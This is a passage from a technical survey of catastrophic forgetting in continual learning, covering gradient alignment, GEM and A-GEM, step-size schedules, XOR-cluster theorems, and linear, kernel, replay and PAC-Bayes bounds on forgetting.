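Smoothness also gives the reverse inequality, so forgetting differs from −G by at most the squared-step term. In the two-task example, suppose the training averages are exactly 0 and 1. At a weight w between them, the gradients on the two tasks are w and w − 1, which have opposite signs. With η = 0.01, −G is about 0.4975 over the second task, and the curvature of the loss adds 0.0025 to make up the rise of 0.5.

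The table compares three step-size schedules for L = β = 1, T = 1,000, K = 10 and k = 1, with η = 0.01 for the constant schedule and c = 0.1 for the others.

| Step size at step t of task j | Squared-step term | Value | Sum of step sizes after task k |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | βη²L²T(K − k)/2 | 0.45 | 90 |
| c/t, restarting at each task | βc²L²(2 − 1/T)(K − k)/2 | 0.090 | 6.7 |
| c/((j − 1)T + t), continuing | βc²L²(1/k − 1/K)/(2T) | 0.0000045 | 0.23 |

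The last column matters because −G can be as large as L² times the sum of the step sizes. If the gradients of the old and new tasks point in opposite directions throughout training, the theorem is no better than the trivial bound, which multiplies L by the largest distance the weights can move. The theorem is useful only when G is known, and measuring G requires a finished run and examples from the old task.

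For convex losses and a constant step size, adding the stability bounds for the two gaps gives a bound on the test-time forgetting averaged over all tasks except the last:

average of −G + βη²L²TK/4 + 4ηL²T/n.

With the values above and n = 10,000, the second term is 0.25 and the third is 0.004. The generalisation gaps that stability controls are therefore a small part of this bound, and increasing n directly reduces only that part.

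### Curvature and distance

An older estimate uses only the end points of training. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, assume that training on task k ends at a minimum, where ∇R̂ₖ is zero. If H is the Hessian of R̂ₖ at that point and Δ = w⁽ᴷ⁾ − w⁽ᵏ⁾, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

train-time forgetting ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½ λ_max ‖Δ‖²,

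where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of H. In the two-task example the curvature and the distance are both 1, so the estimate is exactly 0.5. For a neural network it is only an approximation, and the upper bound can be very loose, because a movement in a space of many dimensions rarely follows the direction of greatest curvature.

The formula suggests that forgetting can be reduced by finding a flatter minimum on the old task and by moving the parameters less on the new one. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this on two tasks, each made by applying a fixed shuffle to the pixels of the MNIST images. They compared ordinary training with a regime meant to find flat minima, which used techniques such as dropout, small batches and a large initial step size that decays. Their measure of forgetting was 19.4 with ordinary training on both tasks, 12.5 with the flat-minimum regime on the second task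 only, 4.8 with it on the first task only, and 1.6 with it on both. They also suggest lowering the step size slightly from one task to the next.

### Removing the conflict between gradients

If negative alignment causes forgetting, an algorithm can change each step so that the alignment is never negative. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) proposed one such method, GEM, in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. GEM stores some examples from every task. At each step on a new task, it computes the new task's gradient g and, for each earlier task i, the gradient gᵢ of the loss on that task's stored examples. If ⟨g, gᵢ⟩ is negative for any i, GEM replaces g with the closest vector g̃ that satisfies ⟨g̃, gᵢ⟩ ≥ 0 for every earlier task. Finding g̃ is a quadratic optimisation problem, which GEM solves in a form with one variable per earlier task, however many parameters the network has.

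Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, reduced the cost by using a single constraint. Their method, A-GEM, computes one gradient g_ref on a random batch of stored examples from all earlier tasks. If ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is negative, it uses

g̃ = g − (⟨g, g_ref⟩/‖g_ref‖²) g_ref.

A-GEM protects the average loss over old tasks, while GEM protects the loss on each one. Suppose the new gradient is (1, 0) and two old tasks have gradients (3, −2) and (−1, 1). The average old gradient is (1, −0.5), which does not conflict with the new gradient, so A-GEM leaves it unchanged. To first order, the step then lowers the loss on the first old task by 3η and raises the loss on the second by η. GEM replaces the new gradient with (0.5, 0.5), which lowers the first loss by 0.5η and leaves the second unchanged. The average old loss then falls a quarter as much as with A-GEM,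 and the new task's loss falls half as much.

GEM assumes that the loss is nearly linear over one step and that the stored examples represent the old task well. Without the first assumption, the smoothness argument still limits the total rise in the loss on the stored examples. Projection never makes the gradient longer, so this rise is at most the squared-step term, which is 0.45 for the constant schedule in the table. The loss on old examples outside the memory can rise by more than this.

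Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on 20 tasks of rotated digits with 1,000 examples each, using a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They measured backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the end of training on each one and the end of the sequence.

| Method | Accuracy, 1 pass per task | Backward transfer, 1 pass | Accuracy, 5 passes per task | Backward transfer, 5 passes |
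|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 53% | −8 points | 43% | −40 points |
| GEM | 86% | +5 points | 89% | −2 points |
| Plain SGD, all tasks shuffled together | 83% | – | 89% | – |

Under plain SGD, longer training on each task made forgetting much worse. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) argues that Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) makes poor use of its stored examples, because it only uses them to restrict steps on the new task and never trains on them to lower the combined loss on old and new tasks.

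### Tasks made of XOR clusters

Taheri and colleagues chose data for which they could calculate forgetting before any training. Each task has two perpendicular centres, μ₊ and μ₋, both of length about 1/√d, where d is the number of input coordinates. An input with label +1 is μ₊ or −μ₊, with equal probability, plus Gaussian noise. An input with label −1 is generated the same way from μ₋. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 1/√d divided by a power of log d. Within each class, x and −x are equally likely, so no linear classifier through the origin does better than chance. Centres from different tasks are also perpendicular, and K may grow at most like a power of log d.

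The model is again the wide two-layer network with activation u²/2, trained by full-batch GD from Gaussian random weights in the region where the hinge loss is linear. Let Aⱼ be the average of y x xᵀ over the training examples of task j. As shown earlier, a step on task j adds (η/√m) a Aⱼv to the weight vector v of a neuron with output sign a. In the limit of infinite width, T such steps change the output on any input x by

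ηT xᵀAⱼx.

With unlimited data, the noise cancels between the two classes and Aⱼ = ½(μ₊μ₊ᵀ − μ₋μ₋ᵀ). If x is the centre μ₊ of the same task, the output rises by ηT/(2d²), so learning the task requires ηT of order d². If x is a centre of any other task, the output does not change, so there is no forgetting.

Averaging the change in loss over the training examples of task k gives a simple formula for train-time forgetting in the infinitely wide network:

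R̂ₖ(w⁽ᴷ⁾) − R̂ₖ(w⁽ᵏ⁾) = −ηT Σⱼ tr(AₖAⱼ),

where j runs from k + 1 to K and tr denotes the trace. This is exactly −G. The inner product of the gradients of tasks k and j is tr(AₖAⱼ) at every step, and there is no squared-step term because the loss is linear in the weights. The alignment therefore depends only on the data.

The formula also covers tasks that are not perpendicular. Suppose a later task has the same clusters as task k with the labels swapped. With plenty of data and little noise, tr(AₖAⱼ) is −1/(2d²), and the loss on task k rises by ηT/(2d²), which cancels everything the network learned on that task. If the labels are the same, the loss falls by the same amount.

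### Sampling, noise and width

For perpendicular tasks, three imperfections remain: finite datasets, noisy inputs and finite width. Theorem 2.1 of Taheri and colleagues bounds their combined effect. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the size of train-time forgetting is, with high probability, at most

ηT√(K − k)/(d√n) + ηT√(K − k)/(d² (log d)^a) + (ηT)²K²/√m

for some power a > 0.

The term with √n comes from the finite datasets of the later tasks. With few examples, the noise in Aⱼ does not cancel fully, so Aⱼ has random components that overlap with the inputs of task k. Training on task j then changes the outputs on those inputs, even though the two tasks have nothing in common. Averaging over more examples of task j shrinks these components, so more data on later tasks reduces forgetting of earlier ones. Increasing n from 500 to 6,000 lowers this term by a factor of about 3.5.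 The effects of different later tasks have random signs, so their sum grows as √(K − k) instead of K − k.

More data cannot remove the term with (log d)^a. It comes from the noise in the inputs of task k, which by chance overlaps slightly with the centres of later tasks. The final term is the error of the linear approximation, which arises because the weights move a distance of order ηTK over the whole sequence.

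When ηT is of order d², the sampling and width terms become small at the scalings given earlier, with n of order d²K and m of order d⁸K⁴, up to logarithms. The remaining forgetting tends to zero only as an inverse power of log d. For d = 50 and K = 3, these scalings give 7,500 examples and about 3 × 10¹⁵ neurons.

Under the same conditions, the training loss is also small on every task at the end of the sequence (Theorem 2.2). This depends on the constant in ηT. In the wide, noiseless case, the loss after training is 1 − ηT/(2d²), which is still 0.5 at ηT = d². It approaches zero only as ηT approaches 2d², and beyond that point the hinge loss is no longer linear.

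The bound on the average loss is also conservative, because the proof limits the change on every training example separately. The datasets of different tasks are independent and their centres are perpendicular, so in the infinitely wide network the expected value of tr(AₖAⱼ) is zero for every n. Later tasks raise some outputs on task k and lower others, and a linear loss averages these changes out, although they can still cause misclassifications.

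### Pulling the weights back

Taheri and colleagues also studied the penalty (λ/2)‖w − w⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾‖² from the earlier discussion of convex losses. They show that, in the setting of the XOR theorems, it does nothing that a smaller step size could not do. In an infinitely wide network with a linear loss, the gradient of the training loss is a constant vector g during each task. Let uₜ be the displacement from w⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ after t steps. Then

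uₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)uₜ − ηg, and so u_T = −ηα_T g, with α_T = (1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵀ)/(ηλ).

Without the penalty, u_T would be −ηTg. The penalised run therefore ends each task at the same weights as an unpenalised run with step size ηα_T/T. If ηλ = 0.01 and T = 100, α_T is about 63, so 100 steps with the penalty move the weights as far as 63 steps without it. At this value of ηλ, the penalised run never moves the weights further than 100 unpenalised steps would, however long the task lasts.

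Rescaling the step size doesn't improve the balance between learning and forgetting much. The amount the network learns about a task is proportional to ηT, as are the sampling and noise terms in the forgetting bound, so a smaller effective step reduces them all by the same factor. Only the width term falls faster, because it depends on (ηT)². The first task is trained without the penalty, so the penalty on later tasks does protect it, but those later tasks learn less.

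The equivalence depends on the gradient staying constant. With the logistic loss, the gradient shrinks as the fit improves, even in the kernel regime. The result also doesn't cover methods that penalise changes to some weights more than others, such as elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how important each weight was for earlier tasks. Such a penalty changes the direction in which the weights move as well as how far they move.

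### Experiments on clusters, digits and clothing

Taheri and colleagues tested the direction of these predictions on networks far narrower than the theorems require. In one experiment, they trained a quadratic network with 1,000 neurons on three XOR tasks with d = 50, η = 2 and T = 200. They kept the first dataset fixed and gave the later tasks 500, 2,000 or 6,000 examples each. (The panels on their slides give 1,000 examples for the first task, while the caption gives 2,500.) As the later datasets grew, the training error on the first task rose less during the later tasks. The pattern was the same with the logistic loss and with two common activations, ReLU and its smoother relative GELU.

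Longer training lowered the loss on the first task just after that task, but raised it by the end of the sequence. The experiments compared T = 4,000 with T = 2,000, using six tasks, 2,000 neurons, GELU and the logistic loss. Both effects appeared with 200, 800 and 2,000 examples per task, and larger datasets reduced the rise in loss.

To test the effect of width, Taheri and colleagues trained quadratic networks with 100 to 10,000 neurons on three tasks with 5,000 examples each. Wider networks forgot less, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 neurons made almost no difference. This fits the theorem, whose sampling and noise terms do not depend on the width m. It also suggests that the width the theorem requires, of order d⁸K⁴, is much larger than necessary, at least for data like these.

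The experiments on real images used small datasets and two-layer networks.

| Data | Tasks | Examples in first task | Examples in each later task | Width m | Steps T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 or 1, then 2 or 3 | 50 | 5 to 500 | 500 | 50 |
| MNIST | 4 or 5, then 6 or 7 | 50 | 20 to 1,000 | 500 | 200 |
| FashionMNIST | four pairs of clothing classes | 200 | varied | 2,000 | 2,000 |

In both MNIST experiments, averaged over 15 runs, train-time forgetting of the first task generally fell as the second dataset grew. The loss on the first FashionMNIST task followed the same pattern. These images are not XOR clusters with perpendicular centres, so the effect of sample size also occurs outside the theorem's assumptions.

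Transformers gave less consistent results. On two tasks made from Gaussian clusters, a small one-layer transformer forgot less as the second dataset grew. In a larger version, extra data reduced forgetting only up to about 250 examples, then increased it. Taheri and colleagues suspect that the larger model's more complex loss is the cause, but they have not tested this.

All these experiments check whether forgetting rises or falls with n, T, K and m. They do not test the predicted powers, such as 1/√n or √(K − k), and they provide little information about the constants that the theorem leaves out.

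### Experiments with step-size schedules

Zheng and colleagues used larger networks and SGD. They trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, on Split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 classes of small photographs into ten tasks of ten classes. They used three random seeds, initial step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1 and between 10 and 100 passes per task. They repeated the study with ResNet-18, a deeper network, on Split MiniImageNet, which has 20 tasks of five classes.

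The two decaying schedules generally produced smaller generalisation gaps and less forgetting than a constant step size, with similar results on the two benchmarks. In a separate test on Split CIFAR-100, the number of examples per task ranged from 500 to 4,500, while the number of updates stayed fixed at 3,550 per task. Both the gap just after each task and the delayed gap shrank with more examples, as the stability bounds predict.

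The experiments average the absolute gap of individual runs, whereas the theorems bound the absolute value of an expected gap. Zheng and colleagues also did not estimate L or β, so their results cannot show how close the bounds are to the measured gaps. Neither they nor Taheri and colleagues changed one training example and compared the runs with and without the change through later tasks, which would have tested the amplification factors directly.

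They measured gradient alignment on Split CIFAR-100 by setting aside up to 256 training images from each old task and, at every later update, comparing the gradient on a batch of these images with the gradient that SGD used. Under continuing decay, −G and train-time forgetting were close and fluctuated together from task to task. With restarted steps, the two were visibly further apart. With a constant step size, G was large and positive, especially for the earliest tasks, although this schedule generally caused the most forgetting.

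When steps are large, the loss on an old task can stay high even though alignment is positive, so a positive G is not evidence of retention. Suppose the old loss has risen and then levelled off. Since it no longer changes, the alignment term must on average cancel the squared-step term. If the curvature raises the old loss at each step, G therefore keeps growing while the old loss stays high.

### Low forgetting and low accuracy

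Continuing decay kept forgetting close to zero in nearly every setting but gave the lowest accuracy of the three schedules, probably because of the limit on movement noted earlier. The table gives the sum of the step sizes during the tenth task, assuming the step size decays at every update, as in the theorem, with c = 0.1 and 3,550 updates per task.

| Schedule | Sum of step sizes in task 10 |
|---|---|
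| Constant, η = 0.1 | 355 |
| Restarted at each task | 0.88 |
| Continuing across tasks | 0.011 |

If the learning rate keeps decaying across tasks, the network hardly changes after the first few. A model that stops changing is perfectly stable and forgets nothing, but it also learns nothing new. Its forgetting is zero even on tasks it never learned, because forgetting is the increase in a task's loss after training on that task ends. The final loss on task k is the loss just after training on it plus the forgetting, so a schedule has to keep this sum low rather than the forgetting alone.

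This conflict between retention and new learning is called the stability–plasticity dilemma. Here, stability means keeping old abilities, not insensitivity to one training example. Zheng and colleagues found the same conflict when they shortened training or reduced the initial step size. Forgetting usually fell, but average accuracy did not necessarily improve.

They also compared plain SGD, GEM and A-GEM on Split CIFAR-100. GEM had the highest accuracy and the least forgetting with both constant and restarted step sizes, and its advantage was larger with constant ones. When the step size kept decaying, all three methods had backward transfer near zero and similarly low accuracy, because the steps were too small for changing their direction to matter.

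## Bounds on forgetting from other arguments

Stability arguments bound only the generalisation gaps within test-time forgetting. Other arguments bound train-time forgetting, or the whole loss on old tasks, under different assumptions.

### One task as one step of SGD

In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2026) prove that, in linear regression, training on a task to convergence with GD or SGD has the same effect as a single step of SGD on a modified loss. They then bound forgetting, assuming that the tasks come in random order and are jointly realisable, meaning that some weight vector w* fits every example of every task exactly.

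Suppose the model starts at zero, every input has length at most 1, and the loss is half the squared error. GD moves the weights only in directions spanned by the task's inputs, so it converges to the exact fit nearest to its starting point. Let fⱼ(w) be half the squared distance from w to the nearest weights that fit task j. The gradient of fⱼ at w is w minus those nearest weights, so one gradient step of size 1 reaches them. Learning K tasks is therefore equivalent to K steps of SGD in which each task is treated as a single example. Each fⱼ is convex and 1-smooth, and the training loss R̂ⱼ(w) never exceeds fⱼ(w).

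For example, let each task have a single training example. Task A has the input (1/√2, 1/√2) and the label √2, so an exact fit requires w₁ + w₂ = 2. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the label 2, so an exact fit requires w₁ = 2. The weights that fit both tasks are w* = (2, 0). Training on A takes the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and training on B then takes them to (2, 1), where the loss on A is 0.25. After a second round on both tasks, the weights are (2, 0.5) and the loss on A is 0.0625.

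Evron and colleagues measure train-time forgetting averaged over all K tasks. Let D be the length of w*. Their proof has four steps.

1. By Pythagoras' theorem, learning task j reduces the squared distance to w* by exactly ‖w⁽ʲ⁾ − w⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾‖². These reductions add up to at most D².
2. Compare the run with one that skips task j. The two runs are ‖w⁽ʲ⁾ − w⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾‖ apart just after task j, and later tasks never push them further apart. Averaged over j, their final squared distance is at most D²/K.
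3. In a random order, the skipped task is interchangeable with the next task. The run that skips task j therefore has the same expected loss on it as w⁽ᴷ⁻¹⁾ has on the next task.
4. Since (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², expected forgetting is at most D²/K plus twice the expected loss of w⁽ᴷ⁻¹⁾ on the next task.

Bounding the last model's loss on the next task still requires an optimisation argument. The first step of that argument bounds the average of this loss over the run by D²/(2K), but the last model's loss could be higher than the average.

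The second step is a leave-one-out stability argument with tasks in place of examples, although Evron and colleagues do not present it as one. They use stability explicitly, by swapping whole tasks, in a general theorem on SGD where each example is used once and in a bound for classification. The regression rates do not rely on the lemma about swapping tasks.

### How many tasks the linear bounds need

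The weights never get further than D from w*, so the loss on any task is at most D²/2, and a bound on forgetting is informative only if it is below D²/2. In the table, d is the number of parameters and r̄ is the average rank of a task's data, where rank is the number of independent directions among the task's inputs. The last column uses d − r̄ = 100 for bounds that depend on the dimension.

| Source | Random order | Bound on expected forgetting, divided by D² | Tasks needed to get below 1/2 |
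|---|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues | Tasks may repeat | 5/(K − 1)^(1/4) | about 10,000 |
| Evron and colleagues | Each task once | 7/(K − 1)^(1/4) | about 38,000 |
| Evron and colleagues | Tasks may repeat | 3√(d − r̄)/(2(K − 2)) | about 32 |
| Evron and colleagues | Each task once | (d − r̄ + 1)/(K − 1) | about 200 |
| Attia and colleagues | Tasks may repeat | 6/√K + 1/K | about 150 |

The last row combines the four steps above with a sharper optimisation bound. Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* that the last model of such a run has expected loss at most of order D²/√K, for any convex, smooth losses with a common minimiser. The best known lower bound on forgetting is of order 1/K, so the exact rate remains open.

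The results for tasks that appear only once are more surprising, because they show that a random order can prevent catastrophic forgetting without any repetition. In an unfavourable fixed order, forgetting can stay above a positive constant however many tasks follow. Evron and colleagues point out that many benchmarks, such as MNIST with shuffled pixels, effectively use a random task order, so forgetting may fall over a long sequence even if the method under test contributes nothing.

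Stopping before convergence on each task tightens the bound. If each task moves the weights only a fraction 1/log₂K of the way to the nearest exact fit, the theorem of Attia and colleagues bounds the expected loss on a random task by about 6D² log₂K/K. For K = 1,000 this is 0.06D², compared with 0.095D² when training fits each task exactly. They cite a concurrent result by Levinstein and colleagues, which achieves a rate of 1/K by either adding a penalty or limiting the number of steps on each task.

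Evron and colleagues also study classification tasks that one linear classifier can separate. They train on each task with a very weak penalty on moving away from the previous weights. As the penalty tends to zero, learning a task is again a projection, now onto the set of weights that give every example in that task a margin of at least 1. The forgetting bound is again of order 1/K^(1/4).

All these bounds concern the training examples, so n appears in them only indirectly, through r̄. A bound on test-time forgetting would also need a bound on the delayed generalisation gap. The earlier stability bounds for convex losses cannot be used directly for this, because they grow with T, and fitting a task to convergence may take arbitrarily many steps.

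### Linear tasks with random inputs

With stronger assumptions on the data, it is possible to calculate test-time forgetting exactly. Lin, Ju and colleagues, in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, gave the first explicit formula for linear models with more parameters than examples. He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, derive one for two tasks with Gaussian inputs. Suppose the labels have no noise, the tasks have n₁ and n₂ examples, and the true weights are u₁ and u₂. If training updates all d parameters, the formula for squared error reduces to

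expected forgetting = (n₂/d) [‖u₂ − u₁‖² − (1 − n₁/d)‖u₁‖²].

With d = 1,000, n₁ = n₂ = 200 and perpendicular true weights of length 1, forgetting is 0.24. With identical true weights it is −0.16, because the second task's data add information about the same weights.

If the tasks differ enough, more data on the second task increases forgetting. Taheri and colleagues found that it reduces forgetting in their cluster problem, where the training procedure is different. Here, each new example adds a constraint that the weights must satisfy exactly, so more examples move the weights further. In the cluster problem, training time is fixed, so extra examples mainly average out noise.

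### Forgetting during training in the kernel regime

In the kernel regime, the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) = ⟨∇Φ(w₀, x), ∇Φ(w₀, x′)⟩ determines how training on x′ affects the output on x. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (2020) proved a generalisation bound for continual learning in this regime, both for SGD and for a method that keeps new steps perpendicular to old gradients. Doan, Abbana Bennani and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* that forgetting is more severe when tasks align more closely.

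Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Forgetting and Generalization in Continual Learning*, follow forgetting throughout training instead of only at convergence. (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, who proved the stability bounds for general losses, are a different group.) They use kernel gradient flow, gradient descent with infinitely small steps in the kernel regime. They find that a smaller Lipschitz constant of the loss and a smaller kernel between tasks together reduce forgetting and improve generalisation.

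A short calculation shows why both quantities matter. During training on task j, the output on an old input x changes at the rate

−(1/n) Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on xᵢ. If this slope is at most s in size and |Θ(x, xᵢ)| is at most b, the loss on x changes at a rate of at most s²b. With s = 1, b = 0.001 and a training time of 100, one later task can raise the old loss by at most 0.1. In the infinitely wide quadratic network of Taheri and colleagues, Θ(x, x′) is ⟨x, x′⟩², which is zero for centres of different tasks because they are perpendicular.

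Zheng, Wang and colleagues need two bounds to limit test-time forgetting from above: an upper bound on the final population risk on task k, and a lower bound on that risk just after training on task k. Suppose training on task k stops early, with a risk of 0.30, and later tasks raise this to 0.40. If we know only that the final risk is at most 0.45, forgetting could be as high as 0.45. If we also know that the earlier risk is at least 0.25, forgetting is at most 0.20. The lower bound matters less if the model has learned task k almost perfectly.

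Both bounds come from a uniform convergence argument based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random signs on the training inputs. Uniform stability also limits the expected gap in both directions.

The analysis also led to a training method, OGD+, which removes from each new gradient the part that lies in the span of the gradients on all earlier examples. In the kernel regime, this leaves the outputs on those examples unchanged. A further method, OPGD, also penalises the length of the gradient. Both depend on the kernel staying nearly constant, and the 2020 paper found that changes in the kernel weaken this kind of protection in narrower networks.

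### Replay and mutual information

With replay, the model trains on a buffer of b stored examples as well as the n examples of the current task. Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, bound the generalisation gap by the mutual information I between the final weights and these b + n examples. Mutual information is zero if the weights are independent of the examples, and it grows as the weights reveal more about them. For losses between 0 and 1, their first bound, for a given buffer size, is

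|expected gap| ≤ √(I/(2(b + n))).

With b = 400, n = 1,000 and I = 14, this is 0.07. The bound needs no Lipschitz or smoothness constant. However, the value of I can be infinite when training is deterministic and the weights are continuous.

Wen and colleagues treat the loss on the buffer and the current task as an unbiased estimate of the average loss over all tasks, but this holds only if the buffer is as large as all the old datasets combined. With five tasks and the values above, the current task has 71% of the weight instead of 20%. A fixed model with a loss of 0 on the current task and 1 on the four old ones is independent of the data, so I = 0, but its average loss over the tasks is 0.8 and its expected training loss is 0.29. The bound therefore holds only if the population risk gives each task the same weight as the training loss does.

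Replay adds examples to the denominator, but it may also raise I in the numerator, because the weights may retain more information about the data. Wen and colleagues state that enlarging the buffer never lowers the bound, and conclude that a buffer of one example is best. The first claim cannot hold for every algorithm, because if the final model ignores the buffer, a larger one leaves I unchanged and lowers the bound. The bound also does not measure the main benefit of replay, which is a lower training loss on old tasks.

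Mutual information with all the weights is hard to estimate, so Wen and colleagues also derive bounds based on losses. For each pair of examples, they toss a fair coin to decide which one to train on, then record the loss on both. The bound depends on how much information the two losses contain about the coin toss.

Suppose the model labels every training example correctly and 10% of the held-out examples wrongly. The losses determine the coin toss for 10% of the pairs and give no information about the rest, so the mutual information is 0.1 log 2. The square-root bound gives a gap of at most 0.37, and a sharper formula for zero training error gives exactly 0.1. But this calculation uses the held-out losses, which already give a direct estimate of the gap.

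The experiments split MNIST and CIFAR-10 into five two-class tasks each. A small convolutional network learned the MNIST tasks, and a pre-trained ResNet-50 learned the CIFAR-10 tasks. As the number of training examples grew, the computed bounds fell along with the measured gap. The sharper bounds, designed for small training error, were closest to the gap, and all the bounds remained informative when some MNIST labels were wrong. Wen and colleagues describe the agreement as close but show it only in plots, without giving numerical differences.

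### A PAC-Bayes bound on the old loss

PAC-Bayes theory studies randomised models. Training produces a probability distribution over weights, and the bound depends on how far this distribution moves from an earlier one. Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, use the distribution Q₁ learned on the first task as the reference for the distribution Q₂ learned on the second. Write R₁(Q) for the average of R₁(w) when w is drawn from Q, and similarly for the training loss. If losses lie between 0 and M and λ > 0 is fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the second dataset, every Q₂ satisfies

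R₁(Q₂) ≤ R̂₂(Q₂) + KL(Q₂‖Q₁)/λ + A + λM²/(8n) + log(1/δ)/λ,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and

A = (1/λ) log E exp(λ[R₁(w) − R₂(w)]), with w drawn from Q₁.

Subtracting R₁(Q₁) from both sides gives a bound on test-time forgetting. The bound uses the training loss on the new task instead of the loss on the old task, and A accounts for the difference between the two tasks. Here n is the size of the second dataset, whereas in the stability bound for the delayed gap it is the size of the first.

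With n = 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the sum of the last two terms is smallest at λ ≈ 490, where it equals 0.012. A divergence of 50 then adds 0.10. The term A can be much larger because the exponential gives most weight to the worst models. If 1% of the models in Q₁ have a risk 0.3 higher on the old task than on the new one, A is at least 0.29.

Friedman and Meir use the bound to derive an algorithm that minimises the training loss plus the KL divergence divided by λ on each new task. For Gaussian distributions with equal, fixed variance, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their means, so this term resembles the earlier penalty that pulls weights back to their previous values.

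They tested it on sequences of 100 two-class problems with ten-dimensional inputs. The table gives average losses in per cent.

| Change between tasks | Final loss on old tasks | Bound | Forgetting | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks similar | 3.2 | 5.3 | −11.5 | −9.4 |
| Gradual change | 2.8 | 4.8 | −10.6 | −8.6 |
| Abrupt change halfway | 10.2 | 12.0 | −7.4 | −5.6 |

The bounds are within about two percentage points of the measured values. However, forgetting was negative in every case, probably because the layers shared by all tasks kept improving, so these final results do not test the bound under catastrophic forgetting. Computing A required test examples from old tasks, which are enough to measure forgetting directly.

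Another of their theorems covers Gibbs distributions, which multiply each model's probability by a factor that decreases exponentially with its training loss on each task. The order of tasks then has no direct effect on the final distribution. If models that do well on task k also tend to do well on the others, the expected final loss on task k is at most λM²/(8n) plus the average loss of models drawn before any training. This bound does not grow with K, but without a stronger assumption it mainly guarantees that the final model is not much worse than an untrained one.

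### The assumptions side by side

The table includes the two stability analyses for comparison. The sample sizes it lists are those that appear explicitly in the bounds or, for the kernel analysis, in the complexity measure.

| Source | What it bounds or calculates | Model | Task order and data | Does sample size appear? | When can one compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taheri and colleagues, stability | Delayed gap | Wide two-layer network | Any order; any later data | Yes, for task k | Before training; the version with later training losses, only afterwards |
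| Zheng, Sun and colleagues, stability | Delayed gap | Any model with a Lipschitz, smooth loss | Any order; any later data | Yes, for task k | Before training, if L and β are known |
| Evron and colleagues | Train-time forgetting | Linear, fitted to convergence | Random order; one weight vector fits all tasks | No, except through rank | Before training, if D is known |
| He and colleagues | Test-time forgetting | Linear, more parameters than examples | Two tasks; Gaussian inputs | Yes, for both tasks | Before training, if the true weights and noise are known |
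| Zheng, Wang and colleagues | Test-time forgetting | Network in the kernel regime | A sequence of tasks; the kernel between them matters | Through Rademacher complexity | The kernel before training; training losses need a run or a simulation |
| Wen and colleagues | Gap on buffer and current task | Any; computed versions use zero-one loss | Random buffer; task weights must match | Yes, b + n | After training, with held-out examples |
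| Friedman and Meir | Loss on old tasks and test-time forgetting | Distribution over models; bounded loss | Any order; task difference enters through A | Yes, for the newest task | After training, with test examples from old tasks |
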